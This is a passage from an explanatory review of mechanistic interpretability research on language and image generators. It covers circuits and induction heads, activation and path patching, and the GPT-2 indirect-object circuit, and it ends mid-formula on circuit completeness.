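# Reverse engineering circuits and computational primitives in generative image and language models

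## How generative models produce text and images, and what a circuit would explain

A generative model is a neural network that produces new text, images or other data resembling its training examples. The network is a long series of multiplications and additions. Training automatically adjusts the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, changing billions of them in small steps until the outputs improve. Engineers don't write rules for rhyming or for drawing a cat's ears. If a trained model follows such rules, they exist only in its weights, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, though the comparison is imperfect because a neural network never had source code to recover.

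### One token through a language model

Text models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model, the kind behind most chatbots, produces them one at a time. It takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary; a sampling procedure picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

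$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n)=P(t_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}P(t_{i+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i)$$

The usual network for this job is the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its parts in the order the computation reaches them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". The model produces its answer at the last position in the prompt, so the token to trace through the network is "is".

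The model first looks up the token "is" in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. At this point the list carries no information about Dallas. It is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds its output to. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays there until another layer subtracts it. The channel gets crowded because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per dimension have already added something.

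Each block of a transformer has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). Attention is the only part that moves information between positions, so anything the model uses about Dallas has to reach "is" through an attention head. For a receiving position $i$ and the positions $j$ up to and including it, a head computes

$$a_{i,j}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{i,j}\,x_j W_{OV}$$

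where each $x$ is the residual stream at a position and $d_k$ is the length of the vectors that the head compares. The first formula compares a "query" from the receiving position with a "key" from each source position, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The second takes a transformed copy of each source vector, the "value", and adds the copies up in proportion to the weights. Two separate matrices do the two jobs: $W_{QK}$ sets where the head reads, and $W_{OV}$ sets what it writes. A head that puts all its weight on "Dallas" might copy over the city's identity, or its part of speech, or next to nothing, and a plot of the attention weights would look the same in all three cases.

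The MLP layer then works on each position by itself. Each of its neurons has an input direction and an output direction:

$$n_u=g(x\cdot w^{\text{in}}_u),\qquad \text{MLP}(x)=\sum_u n_u\,w^{\text{out}}_u$$

The number $n_u$ is the neuron's activation, and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The further the residual stream points along one direction, the more of another direction the neuron adds to it.

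That is the textbook neuron. Many current models use a gated version called SwiGLU, which Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) and which the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families later adopted, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). A gated neuron has two input directions and multiplies the two readings:

$$n_u=\mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot w^{\text{gate}}_u)\;(x\cdot w^{\text{value}}_u),\qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$$

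Swish is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large. If the value reading is −2, a gate reading of 3 gives an activation of about −5.7, while a gate reading of −3 gives about 0.3 because the gate is nearly closed. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and a negative activation subtracts the output direction. A description of such a neuron must therefore account for two input directions and two signs.

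After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream at "is" into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and a final softmax converts the logits into probabilities, of which "Austin" gets the highest. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, the logit for "Austin" splits exactly into a sum of direct contributions, one from each head, one from each MLP layer and one from the original embedding. Much of the field's method relies on this split. However, transformers also rescale the stream before each layer and again before the unembedding, and as Ferrando and colleagues note, this rescaling is linear only if its scale factor is treated as a constant. That is possible for a single input, but the factor changes from input to input.

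### One image through a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in stages. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, train theirs on straight-line mixtures of an image $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon$$

The network receives the mixture $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and the prompt, and learns to predict $\epsilon-x_0$, the direction that leads from the image to the noise. To generate, one begins at $t=1$ with pure noise and goes the other way. Each denoising step runs the whole network once and moves a distance $\Delta$ against the predicted direction $v$:

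$$z_{t-\Delta}=z_t-\Delta\,v(z_t,t,\text{prompt})$$

The weights are the same at every step; only $z_t$ and $t$ change. If the learned paths were perfectly straight, one step would be enough. In practice the number of steps varies. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) used four with FLUX.1[schnell], an open-weight generator from Black Forest Labs.

The $x_0$ here is usually a compressed code, not pixels. A separately trained encoder shrinks each training image into a small grid of numbers called the latent. The diffusion model works only on latents, and after the last step a decoder turns the finished latent into a picture. A separate network encodes the prompt. Stable Diffusion, the first widely used open model of this type, uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX combine CLIP with the text model T5, while Qwen-Image uses a vision-language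 model, as *DiTailed* (2026) reports. So when a picture comes out wrong, the fault may lie in the text encoder, the denoising network or the decoder.

The two main designs differ in how the denoising network accesses the prompt. In the original Stable Diffusion, that network is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent grid in stages and then enlarges it again. Rombach and colleagues added cross-attention layers to the U-Net in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Cross-attention uses the same arithmetic as the attention head above, except that the queries come from image positions while the keys and values come from the encoded prompt. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) locates these layers at grid widths of 64, 32, 16 and 8. Information flows only from the encoded words to each region of the image, so the encoded words stay the same from the first layer to the last.

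Esser and colleagues argue that feeding in a fixed text encoding is not ideal, and their replacement is a diffusion transformer. It cuts the latent into patches of 2×2 cells and treats each patch as a token. Image tokens and prompt tokens have separate weights and separate residual streams. The two streams meet in joint attention, where the keys and values of both go into a single list:

$$K=[K_{\text{text}};K_{\text{image}}],\qquad V=[V_{\text{text}};V_{\text{image}}]$$

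Every token can then attend to every other, so the vectors at the prompt positions take in information from the image patches and change from block to block. This makes a computation harder to trace. In a U-Net, whatever an image region picks up from the position of the word "cat" came from the text encoder, but deep inside a diffusion transformer the vector at "cat" may already contain information from the partly denoised image. A researcher then has to work out which information came from the text and which from the image. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes this architecture as the one modern generators have adopted in place of the U-Net.

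### Features and circuits

Explaining a network takes more than listing its parts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed the vocabulary that most later work has adopted or disputed. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as "curve at this angle" or "this text is about Texas". It corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the more the activation vector points that way, the more strongly the feature is present. The direction may coincide with a single neuron, but often it doesn't, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One possible reason is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions (the superposition hypothesis).

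*Zoom In* defines a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. Later researchers also build circuits out of attention heads, neurons or whole layers, so a looser working definition is a subset of the model's components, with their connections, that carries out an identifiable computation. Five years after *Zoom In*, Lindsey and colleagues still called their own notion of a feature fuzzy.

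In the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues propose for the Dallas prompt, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that raise the logit of "Austin". Such an explanation identifies the intermediate steps and the parts that carry them out, and it predicts what happens if someone changes a part.

### Active is not the same as used

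Tampering with the model matters because watching it run is weak evidence about how it works. Suppose a neuron fires every time a prompt mentions Texas. Its output might lie in a direction that no later layer reads, so removing the neuron would leave every logit unchanged. Or it might fire alongside another component that actually affects the output.

Attention weights are misleading in a similar way. If a head gives weight 0.9 to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 5, the first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second contributes one of length 0.5. The token with the larger weight therefore contributes less to the output. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers generally consider raw attention weights to be unfaithful explanations. One reason is that the weights don't account for the lengths of the value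 vectors.

Probing has the same problem. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* therefore separates passive diagnostic tools from methods that intervene. Two interventions recur throughout the literature. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, to see how the output changes. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on a different input, to see whether the output changes to match the second input.

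Interventions can also mislead, mostly when they don't change the output. Lindsey and colleagues found direct positive connections from the "Dallas" features to the "Austin" features, in addition to the route through Texas. Cutting either route might therefore leave the answer unchanged, and a careless experimenter would conclude that the cut route did nothing.

### One sentence about a capital, and everything else

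Lindsey and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt with "California" features, which they had found using a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". This is good evidence for a local explanation, which describes what a model does on one input or one narrow task.

The Dallas circuit leaves much about the model unexplained. One of its "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas. That hardly matters on the Dallas prompt, which has nothing to do with law, but Lindsey and colleagues point out that it may matter a lot on other prompts. Someone who understood the Dallas circuit perfectly would still not know what this feature does in a summary of a Texas court case, and the same holds for every head and neuron involved. Their method also takes the attention weights on this one prompt as given, so it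 does not show why the heads attend where they do. A whole-model explanation would have to cover all of this and describe the model's mechanisms in a way that holds across all its inputs.

Researchers can't explain a whole model one prompt at a time, because the number of possible prompts is unlimited. They hope that models reuse a small set of simple operations, or computational primitives, such as copying a token, matching two tokens or binding an attribute to an object. There is some evidence for reuse. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes work by Merullo and colleagues, who found that the circuits for two different tasks share components, including induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses features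 for addition both in arithmetic problems and in very different texts that require a sum. But the review describes the overall evidence as mixed. For example, two models trained from different starting weights developed qualitatively different circuits for modular addition, so operations reused within one model may not appear in another.

### Why images are harder

The Dallas prompt is about ten tokens long, and the network produces the answer in a single run. By contrast, for FLUX.1[schnell] at a resolution of 512×512, Mazur and colleagues count 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions, which pass through 57 blocks. Over four denoising steps, that makes about 350,000 residual-stream vectors for one image.

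The steps multiply the work, and a component's effect can also depend on the step at which it acts. When Mazur and colleagues suppressed a group of "cat" features in the text stream during the first two steps, the cat disappeared from 72.2% of the images. Suppressing them during the last two steps never removed it. A claim that a feature "produces the cat" is therefore incomplete without the step. Each of their circuit diagrams explains the activity of only one feature at one layer, position and step, and doesn't directly explain the finished image.

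The effect of an intervention is also harder to score in an image model. With a language model, the experimenter can compare the logit of "Austin" before and after the intervention. A prompt for a cat on a sofa has no single correct image, and a change in pixel values could mean that the cat has gone or that the sofa has turned a slightly different brown. Mazur and colleagues relied on human judgement in ten of their experiments. Annotators saw pairs of images generated from the same starting noise, one with the intervention and one without, and answered a fixed question without knowing which was which. Five of the experiments had three annotators, whose agreement was good (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.71 and 0.80). The other five had one annotator each, plus a vision-language model as a second rater.

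## The first circuits read by hand, 2018 to 2022

### Switching off the curtains

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) scored changes to generated images without asking people. They ran the images through a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with the object it belongs to, such as "tree" or "sofa". They could then measure the effect of an intervention by counting pixels.

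They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN's generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass, with no prompt or denoising steps, so each component acts only once per image. During training, a second network learns to distinguish these pictures from real photographs, and the generator learns to produce pictures that the second network classifies as real. Each generator in the study produced one type of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms.

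The middle layers of these generators have 512 units. A unit is a neuron that the network applies at every location, so its output is a coarse map of the picture. To find out what a unit responds to, Bau and colleagues enlarged its map to the size of the image, kept the locations above a threshold, and measured how well they overlapped with the pixels of an object class $c$:

$$\text{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\text{area where unit } u \text{ is active and } c \text{ is present}}{\text{area where unit } u \text{ is active or } c \text{ is present}}$$

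Both areas are averages over many images, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, which is high on this measure, and the tables it matched differed in colour, material and viewpoint. The same layer had 31 units that matched tables or parts of tables, and a layer of the living-room generator had 65 that matched sofas. In a generator with 14 convolutional layers, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects, layers 4 to 7 had many, and the units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

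Human annotators also named the 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator. For 201 of them, at least half of the labels were the same word, so about 60% of the layer had no consistent name. Some of the automatic labels disagreed with the human ones because the images that activate a unit most can differ from those it usually responds to, a problem that recurs in later work. The twenty images that most activated one unit showed mostly sofas, but across 1,000 images it fired mostly on ceilings.

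A match doesn't show that the generator uses the unit, so Bau and colleagues also switched units off and on. They ablated a set of units $U$, or inserted it by setting its activations to the values they typically have where the object is present. The average causal effect is the difference in how much of the object appears:

$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb{E}[\,c \text{ in image with } U \text{ on}\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,c \text{ in image with } U \text{ off}\,]$$

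Testing every set of 20 units out of 512 was infeasible, so the researchers gave each unit an adjustable strength between 0 and 1, used gradient descent to find the strengths with the largest effect, and kept the 20 strongest units.

Switching off a set of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from conference rooms, depending on which set was chosen. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator can rarely omit objects that define a scene, because nearly every conference room in the training data has chairs and building codes require bedroom windows. Alternatively, these objects may depend on more than 20 units. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

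Switching units on was more revealing. The same 20 "door" units, set to the same values, produced doors on different churches with sizes, materials and orientations that matched each building. They produced no door in the sky or on a tree. So the units' effect depends on what later layers do with them in context, and the units don't contain a picture of a door.

The method could also be used to improve some generated images. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 units for which the most strongly activating images contained visible flaws. Switching these units off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical measure of the gap between generated and real images, from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. These figures come from images that strongly activated the flawed units, so they don't describe the generator's average output.

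Bau and colleagues concluded that many units are variables with a causal effect on the objects in the picture. They traced the signal they inserted for a door and found that it grew until about layer 12 and had a larger effect near buildings than near trees or sky. But they did not identify the connections responsible, so they could not explain why a door can't appear in the sky. Identifying those connections would require reading the weights between units.

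### A curve detector, weight by weight

Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, read such weights in InceptionV1, a network that takes a photograph and outputs probabilities for categories such as dog breeds. InceptionV1 does not generate images, but the first people to reverse engineer language models copied the approach. Elhage and colleagues, in a project that Olah led, describe their work on transformers as an attempt to do something similar to the InceptionV1 research.

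*Zoom In* makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and can be rigorously studied and understood. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which can be studied in the same way. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues called all three speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, two of which survive in modern biology, while the other was badly wrong.

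Their clearest example is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron in the family responds to one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. They get most of their input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each simpler detector to each neuron in the family, and each weight sets how much the detector's firing at that location excites or inhibits the neuron.

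When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. The full detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. For a simple detector of the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve bending the opposite way suppresses the full detector. Full detectors of other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

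Olah and colleagues tested their understanding of the algorithm by setting all the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, and its neurons behaved much like the originals. They also confirmed that the neurons responded to synthetic curves, and that when they rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped firing as the next one started. These results are strong evidence for what the neurons mainly do, but the account is incomplete because the neurons also have many smaller weights whose role nobody had worked out. The 5×5 grid is also slightly simplified, since it merges two successive operations and ignores a nonlinearity between them.

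Other neurons were harder to interpret this way. The best-known is 4e:55, which fired on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these have something subtle in common, such as a shared shape. They synthesised images to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and the images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element. They concluded that 4e:55 is polysemantic, a conclusion that researchers revisited in 2026. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

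Olah and colleagues had one clue about where neurons that respond to unrelated things come from. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a dedicated car neuron. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

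They had little evidence for universality and described it as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse detail, in four vision networks, including AlexNet and VGG19. It was an open question whether high-level features and whole circuits also recur across networks.

### Splitting an attention head in two

Attention heads have no counterpart in InceptionV1, so language models required new methods. Elhage and colleagues started with transformers of one or two layers that contain attention heads but no MLP layers. From the residual stream $x$, a head computes a query $x_iW_Q$, a key $x_jW_K$ and a value $x_jW_V$, and multiplies the weighted sum of values by an output matrix $W_O$. The attention score is the product of query and key:

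$$(x_iW_Q)(x_jW_K)^{\top}=x_i\,(W_QW_K^{\top})\,x_j^{\top}=x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}$$

The query and key matrices affect the score only through their product, $W_{QK}$, and the value and output matrices affect the result only through their product, $W_{OV}=W_VW_O$.

In a one-layer model, these matrices can be translated into statements about tokens. At the input, the residual stream is just the embedding of a token, $x_i=t_iW_E$, where $t_i$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token. Leaving out positions, biases and the rescaling of the stream, substitution gives

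$$\text{score}_{i,j}=t_i\,\underbrace{(W_EW_{QK}W_E^{\top})}_{\text{query-key circuit}}\,t_j^{\top}$$

$$\text{logits}_i=t_iW_EW_U+\sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i}a^{h}_{i,j}\;t_j\,\underbrace{(W_EW^{h}_{OV}W_U)}_{\text{output-value circuit}}$$

Each circuit is now a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token. The query-key table lists how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token. The output-value table lists how much attending to an earlier token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. The remaining term, $t_iW_EW_U$, involves no attention, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow which.

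The split also explains a type of mistake. Suppose one head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its query-key table makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its output-value table makes "keep" raise both "mind" and "bay". But the output-value table doesn't depend on the current word, so the head must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such unwanted completions in the weights.

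This is a full understanding of a one-layer model by some standards but not others. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare this to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is fully understood but nobody can hold the whole model in their head.

### Two heads that continue a pattern

A second layer lets attention heads compose, because its heads read a residual stream to which the first-layer heads have already added their outputs. A second-layer head can use such an output in its query (Q-composition), its key (K-composition) or its value (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the second head reads, while V-composition changes what it moves. In V-composition, the pair acts like one additional head whose output-value matrix is the product of the two originals. When Elhage and colleagues removed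 the V-composition paths from a two-layer model, its predictions became only slightly worse. Most of the important composition went through the keys.

K-composition makes the induction head possible. Suppose that a first-layer head always attends to the previous token and copies its identity forward. Position $j$ then holds information about token $j-1$, and the attention score of a second-layer head gains the term

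$$x_i\,W^{(2)}_{QK}\left(x_{j-1}W^{(1)}_{OV}\right)^{\top}$$

This term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. If the matrices give identical tokens a high score, the second head attends to the token right after an earlier copy of the current token.

Suppose a model is given a start marker followed by A B C A and has to predict the token after the second A. The attention scores in this example are invented, but they follow the induction mechanism. Positions preceded by an A score 5, the start marker scores 2 because induction heads attend to it when they find no match, and all other positions score 0.

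| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | nothing | 2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | A | "preceded by start marker" | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | B | "preceded by A" | 5 | 0.93 |
| 3 | C | "preceded by B" | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | A | "preceded by C" | 0 | 0.01 |

The softmax gives position 2 a weight of $e^5/(e^5+e^2+3e^0)=148.4/158.8\approx0.93$. The output-value circuit then copies the attended token. If full attention to a token raises its logit by 6, the head raises the logit of B by about $0.93\times6=5.6$. In a vocabulary of 1,000 initially equally likely tokens, the probability of B goes from 0.1% to about 21%. If the last token had been a new one, D, no position would have matched, and the start marker would have received 65% of the attention. The marker's value vector is small, so the head would have written very little.

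A single head can't do this. It could match the second A only with the first A, and copying from there would predict another A. The previous-token head is just as easy to misjudge, since a plot of its attention shows only that each token attends to the one before it. Its purpose becomes clear only from the keys of the next layer.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about language are useless, but the induction heads still attended to the positions it predicted. The weights also supported the account, since the matching and copying matrices in every induction head of the model had strongly positive eigenvalues, as expected if tokens match themselves and raise their own logits. A software bug caused errors in the original diagram of which heads compose. In the corrected version, the previous-token head is as important as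 before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit is somewhat larger than the textbook one.

### From copying to in-context learning

Language models get better at predicting text as they read more of it, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might account for most of this ability in transformers of any size. They measured the ability by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, so a loss 0.4 lower at the 500th token means this probability is typically about 1.5 times higher there.

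Olsson and colleagues couldn't read the weights of large models as Elhage and colleagues had done, because MLP layers interfere with that analysis, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. Different circuits can fit this definition. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another mechanism, in which the first head retrieves the position of the earlier occurrence and the second head attends one place further on.

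The causal evidence comes from small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. Removing the heads from small models with MLP layers also reduced in-context learning, but they considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most of it. MLP layers can interact with attention in ways that removing one head at a time doesn't measure properly.

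They also changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, a trainable number $\alpha$ lets each head mix the key at a position with the key from the position before:

$$k_j\;\leftarrow\;\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

This performs the previous-token head's function inside a single head. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than usual. The experiment shows that the induction mechanism is enough to produce a large improvement, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms in large models.

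For large models, the main evidence is timing. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. The change in the models' behaviour also fits what induction heads do. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" before the first "Mrs Potter" appears. Over this window, a model became worse at predicting "Potter" there because it now gave more probability to "Dursley".

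Olsson and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this argument. They had no ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so two changes could easily seem to coincide. A common cause is also plausible. If models learn to compose heads in general at this point, induction heads may be only one of several mechanisms that appear together. The mechanism behind the score could also change later in training, even though the score stays constant.

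Olsson and colleagues also looked at individual heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One head that met the behavioural definition of an induction head also attended to the matching words in translations between English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. On similar problems, it gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. These heads seem to match on meaning as well as on exact tokens, which would make induction a much more general operation. But the researchers chose the examples and could not reverse engineer the heads, so the results make the hypothesis plausible but don't measure how much of in-context learning it covers.

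Later experiments extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance, and removing the same number of other heads made little difference to any of the models. The task rewards induction, so the result is only weak evidence about what else these models learn from context. The timing of the jump also varies. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads emerge more slowly when the context is longer.

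## Testing circuits by intervention, 2022 to 2025

Weights are hard to interpret once a model has MLP layers, so from 2022 researchers mostly looked for circuits by changing activations and measuring the effect on the output. Their most common test case was a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues it with "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, in this case the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

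### Patching activations and paths

Activation patching compares this clean prompt with a corrupted one that has a different answer, such as the same sentence ending in "Mary gave a drink to". Suppose that the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt again, but gives one attention head the activation it had on the clean prompt, and the logit difference rises to 2.2. The patch has recovered

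$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}=\frac{2.2+1}{3+1}=80\%$$

of the effect. These percentages don't have to add up to 100, since a second head might also recover 80% when patched alone. The experimenter can also work in the other direction and put a corrupted activation into the clean run. As with the two routes to "Austin", corrupting one of two interchangeable heads may change nothing, whereas restoring one of them repairs the corrupted run. Researchers later used the same technique, under the name causal tracing, to locate concepts in image generators.

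The choice of corrupted prompt affects which heads the experiment can find. For example, a head may detect that the next word should be a name. Its activation is the same on both prompts above, so patching it changes nothing. The experimenter therefore learns how the model chooses between the two names, but not why it outputs a name at all. A corrupted prompt about the weather would reveal this head, along with many others that have little to do with choosing a name.

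Ablation involves a similar choice about what should replace a head's output. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zero ablation and used mean ablation instead. They replaced each head's activation with its average over sentences that had the same templates but three unrelated names. This average keeps information that is constant across the sentences, such as that a name comes next, and removes information that varies, such as which name it is.

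Patching a head measures its total effect, whether it acts on the output directly or through other heads. To separate the routes, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which tests the connection from one sender head to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new prompt, and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its activation from the new prompt. Freeze every other head at its original activation, but recompute the MLP layers.
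3. Save the input that the receiver would get in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the saved input, compute everything after it normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Because the other heads are frozen, the sender can't influence the receiver through them. The receiver can be the final residual stream, or just the query, key or value of a later head. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalised the method to any set of paths, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025).

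### How GPT-2 small picks the indirect object

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They generated the sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. Across 100,000 examples, the model assigned a higher probability to the indirect object ("Mary") than to the subject ("John") 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They propose that the model carries out a three-step algorithm: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

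Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | first "John" | mark "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signal where the earlier "John" is |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | "went" | send the same signal by another route |
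| S-inhibition heads | 4 | last word | second "John" | turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | last word | "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | last word | "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 8 | last word | varies | take over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found these classes by working backwards from the output. Using path patching to the logits, they found three heads that raised the logit difference and two that lowered it. The three that raised it put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To check whether these three heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

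The next question was why these name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". Path patching to their queries identified four earlier heads, and disrupting those four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. They suspected that these heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid, and they built sets of sentences in which one or both signals were wrong. Patching in S-inhibition outputs from those sentences gave logit differences close to

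$$2.31\,S_{\text{position}}+0.99\,S_{\text{name}}$$

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. With both signals inverted, the formula predicts −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. The model then favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token heads and the induction heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Altering the names but not the positions had less than 8% of that effect. So the induction heads' output works here as a pointer to an earlier position, whereas in repeated text these heads copy the next word.

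The account implied that repeating the other name should cause errors, since GPT-2 small finds the subject by detecting a repeated name. With "Mary had a good day" inserted between the two clauses, the model rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the insertion mentioned "John" instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

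The study focuses on how attention heads move information between words and leaves the role of the MLP layers largely unexplained. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed three tests for a circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference after mean-ablating every head outside circuit $C$, and let $M$ be the whole model.

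Faithfulness requires $|F(M)-F(C)|$ to be small. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still omit half the mechanism. If a model runs two identical circuits side by side and either is enough, each is faithful alone. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the model respond alike to further damage. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit,

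$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

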